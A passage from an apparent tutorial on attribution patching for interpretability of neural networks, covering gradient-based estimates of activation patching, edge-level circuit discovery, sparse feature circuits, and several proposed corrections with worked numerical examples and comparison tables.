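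Steps 1 to 3 cost about four runs because a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Step 4 is simple arithmetic and adds almost nothing. For one pair of prompts, this compares with the run counts from the first section as follows:

| What to test | Runs for activation patching | Cost of attribution patching, in runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 heads of GPT-2 small at 14 positions | 2,016 | about 4 | about 500 times |
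| 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small at 14 positions | 516,096 | about 4 | about 129,000 times |
| 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL at 100 positions | 120,000 | about 4 | about 30,000 times |

The last row is Nanda's own example, and he admits that such comparisons are somewhat unfair. A sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter, instead of patching every head at every position. But even the first step takes 1,200 runs for GPT-2 XL, and this approach doesn't help much with neurons.

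When the original run is the one being modified, the gradients depend only on the original prompt and the metric, so trying another contrast prompt takes just one more forward pass.

### Nanda's tests on the name task

Nanda began the work at Anthropic with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. He later tidied it up in his own time and published it as an incomplete project. He tested the estimates on the name task in GPT-2 small by plotting them against the results of real patches.

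The estimates were good for the outputs of single attention heads, for the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside them, and for the outputs of most whole layers. They were bad for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP.

Nanda attributes the poor estimates for the residual stream to the size of the patch. The model normalises the stream before each layer uses it, so whether a change is small depends on the size of the rest of the stream. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream, but a patch to the residual stream replaces all of it. The first MLP has a further problem in GPT-2 small, where later layers seem to use its output in place of the token's own vector, so patching it amounts to swapping one token for another. Since nothing meaningful lies halfway between "Mary" and "John", the slope at one of them is a poor predictor of the effect of switching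 to the other.

These results come from one task in one small model, and Nanda presented the method as a way of finding candidates to test. He suggested taking the components with the highest scores and then actually patching them. He cared much more about missed components than about false positives, because a component that scores too high wastes one run, while one that scores too low may never be tested.

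He even saw an advantage in one kind of error. The Backup Name Mover Heads change what they attend to when a patch disables the main heads. Over a full patch, their adjustments can cancel out and leave little effect to measure. Partway through the change they don't cancel, so the slope is likely to be large, and the method picks out heads that a real patch might have missed.

### What a score measures

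The score estimates a component's total effect on the metric, including its effects through later components. An early head that passes a name to a later head may therefore get a high score even if it has almost no direct effect on the logits.

Adding scores from different layers can count the same effect twice, because a score in an earlier layer includes effects that pass through later layers. Suppose b = 3a and M = 2b, and the patch moves a from 1 to 0. Then b falls from 3 to 0, and M falls from 6 to 0. The score for a is 6 × (−1) = −6, and the score for b is 2 × (−3) = −6. Their sum is −12, twice the actual change in M.

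Within one layer, the heads' scores do sum to the score of the attention layer as a whole, because the heads' outputs all enter the residual stream at the same point and have the same gradient there. True effects don't necessarily add up this way. In the example with M = a · b, patching a alone, b alone, or both in the original run lowers M by 1, but the estimate for patching both is −2.

Like the result of a real patch, a score depends on the contrast and doesn't show what the component does. A head that scores −1.2 might copy the right name, detect that the other name occurs twice, or move another head's result from one position to another. To find out which, researchers have to look at what the head attends to and what it outputs.

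### From components to connections

A component's score also doesn't show which later components use its output. To get that information, researchers studying circuits divide the model's computation into edges. An edge runs from the output of one component, u, to the input of a later one, v. Patching an edge means changing what v receives from u while everything else that reads u still receives the original output.

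The input to v is the sum of what all earlier components have written to the residual stream. Replacing the part that came from u changes this sum by u′ − u, so the estimate is

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · ∂M/∂(input to v)

Every edge into v uses the same gradient, which the backward pass has already computed, so the three passes that score the components can also score all the edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the components are heads and MLPs, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024).

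Suppose a patch raises u from 2 to 5 and two later components read it. The metric rises by 0.5 for each unit that reaches the first and falls by 0.4 for each unit that reaches the second. Since the patch adds 3 units, the edges score +1.5 and −1.2. By the chain rule, a component's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, so u scores only +0.3, and a researcher who ranked components but not edges might overlook u.

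*how to do patching fast*, a post about a software library for circuit finding, describes another way to compute the same number. The library gives every edge an adjustable setting, which the post calls a mask. At 0 the edge carries its original value, at 1 the contrast value, and in between a mixture of the two. The edge's score is the rate at which the metric changes as its mask starts to move from 0, and the software can compute this rate for all edges in one backward pass.

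Nanda had already pointed out that his method could score the connection between any two heads. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this idea into a method for finding circuits called edge attribution patching. They scored every edge over a set of prompt pairs, ranked the edges by absolute score, and kept the top k as the circuit.

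### Comparison with a slower search

The main automated method at the time was ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), introduced earlier that year in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). It uses real patches and works backwards through the model from the output. At each component, it sets the incoming edges to their contrast values one at a time, rerunning the model after each change to measure how much further the output has moved from the intact model's output. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, the edge keeps its contrast value for the rest of the search. Otherwise, the algorithm restores the edge's original value. The restored edges form the circuit.

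One test task was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC tests each edge after removing the ones it has already rejected, so it can detect that an edge matters once its substitute is gone. Edge attribution patching can't detect this because it scores each edge in an otherwise intact model. But ACDC must run the model for every edge it tests. Syed and colleagues say the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of components. That looks like an overstatement, since the published algorithm tests each edge at most once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

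They compared the methods on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand:

| Task | Model | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | choose the name of the person who receives something |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | complete a date range with a later year |
| Docstring | a small four-layer transformer | name the next parameter in the description of a Python function |

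Syed and colleagues treated the hand-made circuits as the right answers. For each possible cut-off, they calculated the share of the circuit's edges that a method found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. The method's score is the area under the curve of one share plotted against the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Edge attribution patching had the largest area on two of the tasks, and a version of ACDC had the largest on the third. That version measured the change in the output by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Attribution patching can't use that metric because every edge would score zero. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so its slope at the starting point is zero, like that of a² at a = 0.

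Attribution patching only approximates patching, yet it beat a method that really patches. Syed and colleagues checked whether its estimates were unusually accurate and found that they were not. On the Docstring task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and, judging by the fitted line, were about twice as large as those effects. The outlying edges that the researchers examined all started at the token and position vectors that enter the first layer.

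So accuracy can't explain the result. One possible explanation is that finding a circuit only requires ranking the important edges above the unimportant ones, which can work even when the scores have large errors. On the name task, only six edges outside the hand-made circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. The circuits used as right answers could also contain mistakes, because people had found them by hand. Syed and colleagues recommended using edge attribution patching to discard most of the edges, then ACDC to search the rest. On the Docstring task, this combination did better than edge attribution patching alone.

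On the name task, the scores near the output also had the expected signs. Edges from the Name Mover Heads had mostly negative scores, because replacing these heads' contribution lowers the right name's score. Edges from the heads that lower the right name's score had mostly positive ones. For heads earlier in the circuit, such as those that detect the repeated name, the scores were centred on zero, so we can't infer much about what these heads do from their signs.

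The way Conmy and colleagues set up the problem has held up better than their algorithm, ACDC. *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a Bau Lab course page, credits ACDC's reputation to the idea that a program can find circuits and that researchers can grade it against known ones. Later methods built on edge attribution patching. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, traces the development from Nanda's method to edge attribution patching and then to versions that average the gradient over several points, a fix the next section explains.

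Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering*, used one of these later versions on three models with up to 8 billion parameters. They ran the same text with and without a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the residual stream to make the model refuse a request or comply with it, and took δ from the difference between the two runs. From the steering layer onwards, the models had 8,790, 124,441 and 195,865 edges. Keeping the steered values on 8% to 11% of these edges was enough to recover 85% of the vector's effect on the metric. In the two smaller models, random sets of twice as many edges recovered less than 10%. They also scored the edges in both directions, since patching steered values into the ordinary run measures a shift towards the steered behaviour and the reverse measures a shift away from it.

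### From components to features

Attention heads and MLPs are large units that each do many jobs, so a circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from features instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a six-layer open model that was very small for 2024.

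An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly. In these autoencoders the part left over accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept this part as an error term, ε, and wrote each activation x as the decoder's usual sum, with v for the feature directions, plus ε:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + ε

With ε included, the two sides are exactly equal, so the model computes just what it did before. But the features and the error term are now steps in the calculation, and a backward pass can give each of them a gradient. The chain rule turns the gradient for x into scores:

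- feature i: (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) · (vᵢ · ∂M/∂x)
- error term: (ε′ − ε) · ∂M/∂x

For example, suppose the activation has two entries and the gradient is (2, −1). Feature 1 points along the first entry and falls from 3 to 1, so its score is −2 × 2 = −4. Feature 2 points along the second and rises from 0 to 2, so its score is 2 × (−1) = −2. If the error term changes by (0.1, 0.3), its score is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The total is −6.1, the same score we get for the whole activation at once. The autoencoder has split that score between the two features and the error term, whose −0.1 is the part the features don't account for.

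Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as the activation has entries, but most are inactive on both prompts, so their estimated effect is zero.

Marks and colleagues found the plain estimate accurate for most features and error terms, but too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream, where Nanda also had trouble. Because their model was small, they had enough compute to average the gradient over ten points between the two prompts, and they used this more accurate version in their experiments.

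To build the graph, they kept the features and error terms whose scores were above a threshold and then scored the edges between them. The change in an upstream node u affects a downstream node d, which affects the metric, so an edge's score multiplies three things:

score(u → d) = (∂M/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u′ − u)

The formula of Syed and colleagues didn't need the middle factor, because a head's output is simply added to the input of a later component. Marks and colleagues needed it because a feature's activation is not a simple sum of earlier features. For edges from one layer's residual stream to the next, they also subtracted the part of the effect that goes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, since that part already has its own edges. They used a second threshold to remove weak edges.

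They tried the method on grammar, with pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and a metric comparing the verb forms that could follow. To see how much of the behaviour a circuit explained, they set every node outside it to its average value and computed

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(nothing)) / (M(whole model) − M(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every node has its average value. The measure is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. The comparison flatters the features, because one error term is a whole vector and can carry far more than one neuron can. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms of the residual stream, performance dropped severely.

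They also labelled one circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with a noun several words back. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the clause in between, and later ones promote the matching verb form. They set a high threshold to keep the labelling manageable, which left 86 nodes. The resulting explanation is easy to follow, but its faithfulness is only 0.21, so it covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

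### Removing what a classifier should not use

Marks and colleagues then tested whether their circuits were useful for changing a model. They trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They wanted to remove its reliance on gender without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

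They computed a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's accuracy on the training data, using zero as the replacement value because there was no contrast prompt. For each feature, they read the passages where it was most active and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to a person's profession and set them to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those features still off.

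The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignored gender would match a person's gender about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained on the biased data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| the same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
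| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features nearly eliminated the classifier's reliance on gender, and after retraining it did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. In the rows that mention balanced labels, Marks and colleagues picked features or neurons by their measured effect on gender accuracy for comparison, using labels that the main method never used. Human judgement matched this approach on profession accuracy and did better on the worst group. They couldn't use human judgement to pick neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

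This case was easy in some ways, because the model was small, there were only two professions, and anyone looking through the features would know that gender was irrelevant. The scores helped identify features that influenced the model's answer, but people had to decide which ones to remove. On the training data, detecting a woman worked as well as detecting a nurse, so features of both kinds could get high scores, and the scores couldn't be used to tell them apart. Marks and colleagues removed a feature that was active on words about women in their biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", but kept one that was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

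## When is the gradient estimate wrong, and can it be repaired?

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the slope at the starting activation poorly predicts how the metric responds to the rest of the change. The metric may be flat where the change begins, large effects of opposite sign may nearly cancel, or the slope may change steadily along the way. Researchers have proposed repairs for all of these problems, and many of the repairs need only a few times as much compute as the plain estimate. No repair works for every component and model, and some estimate something other than the effect of a single patch.

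### Flat regions, cancellation and curvature

Suppose M = ReLU(a − 1) and a patch moves a from 0 to 3. M rises from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. But the slope at a = 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0 × 3 = 0 and misses the effect entirely. If the patch instead moves a from 3 to 0, the slope at the start is 1, so the estimate is 1 × (−3) = −3, which overstates the true effect of −2.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found this problem in attention, where the gradient estimate ranked many important queries and keys far too low. A head uses softmax to turn its matching scores into attention weights, and a weight close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to a small change in a score. If a patch alters a single key, the weight on that key's position is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s measures how far its score is above the others. If the patch lowers s from 6 to −2, the weight falls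 from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at s = 6 is about 0.0025, so the estimated drop is only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

When a patch's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose a patch raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is 90% too low. A slightly larger error in the indirect effect would reverse the estimate's sign.

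The previous section's example, M = a², shows the effect of curvature. When a moves from 1 to 1.5, the estimate is 1.0 and the true effect is 1.25. The second derivative of a² is 2, so the next term of the Taylor series is

½ · δ² · M″ = ½ × 0.25 × 2 = 0.25

which is exactly the missing amount, since a² has no higher terms.

Adding this term doesn't help with every failure. In the ReLU example, the second derivative at the start is zero too. In the attention example, the term raises the estimated drop from 0.02 to 0.10, still far from 0.88.

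### Recomputing attention and blocking layers

Kramár and colleagues repaired the attention failure by computing the softmax exactly. To score a query, they combine the contrast run's query with the original run's keys and recompute the attention weights, which gives the true change in each weight. They then multiply each change by the gradient for that weight and add up the products. If the metric rises by 2 per unit of attention weight in the example above, the score becomes −1.76 instead of −0.04. The method still approximates the rest of the model linearly. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

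For cancellation, they run the backward pass once for each layer of the model, and each time they block the gradient from passing through that layer's output. If the blocked layer carries one of two opposing effects, the other one becomes visible. With L layers, the final score is

(1 / (L − 1)) · Σ |estimate with one layer blocked|

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking a component's own layer always gives zero. In the cancellation example, suppose the model has 12 layers. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 1. It matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible. The method needs L backward passes, or about half that with some reuse of results, and the score loses the effect's sign.

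Kramár and colleagues call the two repairs together AtP*. They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and measured how many runs it took to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat the other shortcuts they tried, such as patching components in blocks. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated texts than on carefully matched prompts. On a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, the exact attention step removed most of the serious misses among queries and keys.

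Blocking layers greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that the plain estimate had missed most badly. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as we would expect if opposing effects had nearly cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects. Blocking helped less for averages over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on the next.

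These tests check how well the estimates rank candidates. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how close the estimated effects were to the true ones, because they assumed that researchers would patch the top candidates anyway.

### Putting a limit on what was missed

Even after both repairs, an important component can still score too low to be tested. Kramár and colleagues therefore developed a statistical check on the components outside the top K:

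1. Choose a random subset of components, patch all of them together and record the change in the metric.
2. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
3. For each component, take the average change for subsets that include it and subtract the average for subsets that don't.
4. Use the spread of the results to find the smallest effect size that the data rule out for every component outside the top K, at a chosen level of confidence.

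Each run provides evidence about every component, so the check can take far less compute than patching them one by one. One test left out the top 1,024 components and calculated limits on the size of any miss at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. When a large miss existed, the limit settled near its true size fairly early. Otherwise, the limit kept falling with more samples.

The check assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. When components can substitute for each other, or only have an effect together, the subtraction in step 3 gives a biased estimate. Under a simple model of such interactions, the bias stays small if each component has only a small chance of being in a subset.

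### Averaging the slope between the prompts

Another way to deal with a flat starting point is to measure the slope at several points along the change. Integrated gradients, a method first used to credit a model's predictions to its inputs, multiplies the average slope by the size of the change, δ. As the number of points grows, the result approaches the exact effect of changing one activation, because the integral of a slope is the total rise.

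In the ReLU example, we can divide the distance from 0 to 3 into five equal steps and take the slope at the middle of each. The slopes at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying their average, 0.6, by the distance of 3 gives an estimate of 1.8, which is closer to the true value of 2 than the original estimate of 0. Taking the slope at the end of each step would give 2.4. Cheng and colleagues used midpoints because, for smooth functions, the error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, and midpoints require no extra computation.

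*Have Faith in Faithfulness* applied this idea to edge attribution patching and called the method EAP-IG. It blends the token vectors of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. Five blends are enough in practice, and each backward pass covers every edge in the model. The paper describes the runtime as similar to the plain method's. But Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, timed both on GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and found that EAP-IG took 4.9 seconds and the plain method 1.6.

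The blends also make KL divergence usable as a metric, because its slope is zero on the original prompt but generally not on a blended one. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, researchers often grade circuits by KL divergence too, so with this choice the search and the evaluation use the same metric.

Blending the prompts changes every component at once, so a component's score may not match the effect of patching it alone. Take M = a · b again, where a and b both go from 1 to 0 and the plain estimate of −1 for a is exact. Along the blend, b shrinks together with a, so the average slope for a is 0.5 and its score is −0.5. The score for b is also −0.5, and the two add up to the joint effect of −1.

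To get single-patch effects from integrated gradients, a researcher has to move each component separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points per head takes 10,240 backward passes for one prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head directly takes only 1,024 forward passes, so this version of integrated gradients is useful for studying errors but makes little sense as a shortcut.

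### Replacing the gradient with a steadier rule

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for passing a prediction's credit back through a network. In practice, this means treating certain quantities as constants during the backward pass:

- the number that normalisation divides by
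- the attention weights
- the part of a neuron's activation function that multiplies its input

The last change is easiest to see with GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, which multiplies its input x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −1 this multiplier is 0.159, so the output is −0.159. The slope there is −0.083 rather than 0.159 because the multiplier also changes with x. If a patch moves x to 0, the output rises by 0.159. Using the slope gives an estimated fall of 0.083, while holding the multiplier at 0.159 gives exactly the right rise. If the patch moves x to +1, the output rises by 1.0. The slope then gives a fall of 0.17, and the fixed multiplier gives a rise of 0.32, which is too small but has the right sign.

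The method still needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared its estimates with real patches on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task, in eight models. It improved on plain estimates most for the residual stream and MLP outputs, large components where Nanda had already found plain estimates unreliable. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patches rose from 0.006 to 0.956. In finding circuits of sparse features in Pythia-70M, the method did about as well as integrated gradients with less computation. However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the scores are the right size, because doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

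Holding the attention weights constant also has a drawback, because a component then gets no credit for changing where a head attends. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that this may discard crucial information. Their method, GIM, lets gradients pass through the attention weights but modifies those gradients.

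They were concerned with attention heads that can get the same information from two places. Suppose a head's attention weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values it reads there are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If we remove the first position, softmax moves all the weight to the second and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we remove both. The gradient for the matching score of position j is

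sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is an attention weight and g is how much the metric rises per unit of that weight. Positions with equal g contribute nothing to each other's gradients, so the first two positions both get a gradient of zero.

During the backward pass, GIM flattens the attention weights by recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature. If the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for the first position is 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08, and the head's use of that position is visible again. GIM also holds the normalisation factor constant and halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if a query is 4X and a key is 5X, with X = 3, their product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180. The slope at X = 3 is 120, which gives an estimated drop of 120 × 3 = 360. Halving the gradient gives the correct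 drop of 180. The second-order term from the a² example would also correct the estimate, because the product is 20X².

The zero gradient in the attention example agrees with activation patching, since actually patching either score alone also has no effect. GIM instead aims to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together. Edin and colleagues report that GIM achieved the best results on the circuit-finding track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well sets of edges reproduce a model's behaviour. But when Zhang and Wang used GIM to estimate the effects of single components, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the question is about one component or several at once.

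### How much of the error comes from the rest of the model?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. In three model families, they found that the curvature of the whole path from a neuron's input to the metric was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

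This comparison is less decisive than it looks. The local correction, as described, is ½ · f″ · δ², where f is the activation function, which gives the missing change in the neuron's output. To get the missing change in the metric, it should also be multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to that output. Without this factor, a poor match is not surprising.

Their own results also point to an important exception. Here are the median relative errors in Pythia-410M, before and after the correction that they recommend:

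| Component | Plain estimate | With second-order correction |
|---|---|---|
| attention head outputs | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| neurons, measured after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| neurons, measured before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same effect on everything downstream. The two rows for neurons therefore differ only by the activation function, which appears to account for most of the 35%. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen to measure neurons after the activation function because the metric is closer to linear there. Zhang and Wang's explanation fits attention heads and the residual stream better, because these have no activation function of their own.

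### Adding the second-order term

For an activation with many entries, the second derivative becomes a table of second derivatives, one for each pair of entries, called the Hessian (H). The corrected estimate is

∇M · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

The full table would be enormous, but the formula uses only H multiplied by δ. Zhang and Wang compute this product by taking the gradient, multiplying it by δ to get a single number, and running a second backward pass from that number. On Pythia-410M, the correction increased the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

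If a patch is very large, one second-order step can overshoot. One remedy is to divide the change into K equal steps, apply the corrected formula at the start of each, and add up the results. For a smooth metric, the upper bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For the factual and Greater-Than tasks, the contrast prompt had a random token in one position:

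| Model and task | Plain | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

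The correction nearly solved the problem on the name task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, and five steps left it only slightly below that of the plain estimate. The correction hardly helped on factual recall.

On what appear to be the same 55 factual prompts, the median error for a head in Pythia-410M was 4.1%, while the error on the five components with the largest effects was 68.7%. The two percentages use different denominators, but they suggest that a low median error can hide large errors on the few components researchers most want to know about.

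It is also unclear why so much error remains. Both the multi-step correction and integrated gradients for separate components should approach the true effect as steps increase. On Pythia's name task, integrated gradients still had an 18.5% error with 35 points, slightly more than with ten. Either the metric changes too abruptly for these methods, or something other than curvature contributes to the measured error.

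Computing the correction separately for each head also takes more computation than a real patch. To avoid this, Zhang and Wang describe computing one product for all components together and taking each one's share. But that share includes interactions with other components that change at the same time. For M = a · b, this shortcut would change the correct estimate of −1 for a into −0.5, the same value that blending the prompts gives.

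### What better estimates change in practice

On the name task in GPT-2 small, one head in layer 4 ranked 7th of 144 by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which estimated its effect as 0.174 instead of 0.765. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads by estimated effect would have missed it. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

The correction made little difference on the task as a whole, since the plain estimates already recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects and the corrected estimates recovered all 20. Across tasks, it barely changed the overall ranking of heads. It matters most for components near the cut-off, where a moderate error determines whether they enter the circuit.

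Zhang and Wang also tested about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small. The correction reduced the average error by more than 80%, but the plain estimates already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects. This is encouraging for crediting predictions to features, though it covers only one task in one small model. The effects of features may be easy to estimate because features, like the outputs of single heads, are usually small parts of the residual stream.

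To identify suspicious estimates, they propose a reliability score:

R = |½ · δᵀHδ| / |plain estimate|

In the a² example, R is 0.25 / 1.0 = 0.25. In the attention example, R is about 4, so the score would flag the estimate even though the correction is far too small. The head in layer 4 had an R of 1.32. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score was much more accurate, with an area under the curve above 0.97, when the quarter of components with the smallest changes or effects was excluded.

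R helps in choosing which components deserve more steps or a real patch. It doesn't reduce the compute needed for the one-step correction, because computing R already requires the correction term. It can also miss a perfectly flat region, as in the ReLU example, where R is zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang handle this case by flagging any estimate of exactly zero.

### Learning the error from a few real patches

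In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) actually patch a small sample of components, measure the errors in their gradient estimates, and use those errors to correct the estimates for the remaining components. This works on a single prompt because many of the errors have the same sign.

One repair is to sort the components by estimated effect, patch a sample drawn evenly from the whole range, and add the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. The rest of the compute budget goes to patching the components with the largest estimates. Suppose the true effects of five sampled neurons differ from their estimates by −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and +0.30. The median, −0.02, is close to the error for four of the five. The mean is +0.044 because of the one extreme case, and adding it would shift most estimates the wrong way.

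With 256 real patches per layer, this correction reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time patching only the largest estimates. It also helped in a model with 32 billion parameters. The correction needed an even sample; using the median error from the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

The correction mainly improves the many small estimates. Patching the neurons with the largest estimates already identified the ten most important ones almost perfectly, so the correction couldn't add much. It is therefore more useful for getting accurate effects across a whole layer than for finding a short list of important neurons.

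Zhang and colleagues also used errors from earlier prompts to correct later ones, since attribution patching often makes similar errors on the same component across prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two models. On the name task, it increased the error by 52% in one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured mostly heads with large estimates, which can misrepresent a head's usual error. Where the correction did help, they calculate that it would take 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the initial patches required.

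### The same method in two robot models

Success with attribution patching in one model is weak evidence that it will work in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied it to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the residual stream in the part of each model that generates movements. Their metric was the difference between the model's predicted movement and the one in a recorded demonstration.

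The estimates closely followed the results of real patches in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. The residual stream is a difficult target for attribution patching in language models too, so the failure in π0.5 is less surprising than the success in GR00T. The models also differ in how they use the instruction. GR00T brings it in through separate attention layers, while π0.5 shares its attention layers with the model that reads it. Whether this explains the difference in accuracy is unknown. Wulff and Cangelosi could not have determined from the scores alone which model's estimates were accurate, so they needed the real patches to check.

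### When to trust a score, correct it or patch exactly

Plain attribution patching is a reasonable choice for ranking many small components, such as attention head outputs, neurons measured after their activation function, and probably sparse features. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for neurons when averaging over many prompts.

Some corrections take little enough compute to use routinely. For queries and keys, recomputing the attention weights removes a known source of misses and takes less compute than two forward passes. For neurons, measuring after the activation function instead of before it takes no extra compute. If the metric is KL divergence, averaging over five blended prompts is standard. The second-order correction is worth trying when the model is small enough to check the result, but a single step can make the estimate worse. If one step and five steps give very different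 answers, neither is safe to report without a real patch.

Real patches are usually the better choice from the start for whole layers and the residual stream, because the changes are large and there are few components to patch. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so patching the residual stream after each layer at all 14 positions of the running example takes 168 runs. For longer prompts, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching blocks of components together and then searching inside the blocks with large effects.

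A published claim that a particular head or feature caused a prediction also needs a real patch, which takes one run per prompt. So does a claim that a component had no effect, since flat regions and cancellation can both produce scores near zero for a component that does have one. If the claim is that two components can replace each other, the researcher has to patch both in the same run.

The scores need testing on a new model or task before anyone relies on them. One test is to patch the 50 components with the highest scores and 50 random ones from the rest, one at a time, which takes 100 runs per prompt. The first group shows how many of the high scores reflect real effects. The second shows whether components with low scores tend to have larger effects than their scores indicate, although a sample of 50 from thousands could easily miss a rare case.

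## How does an attribution graph trace a prediction back through features?

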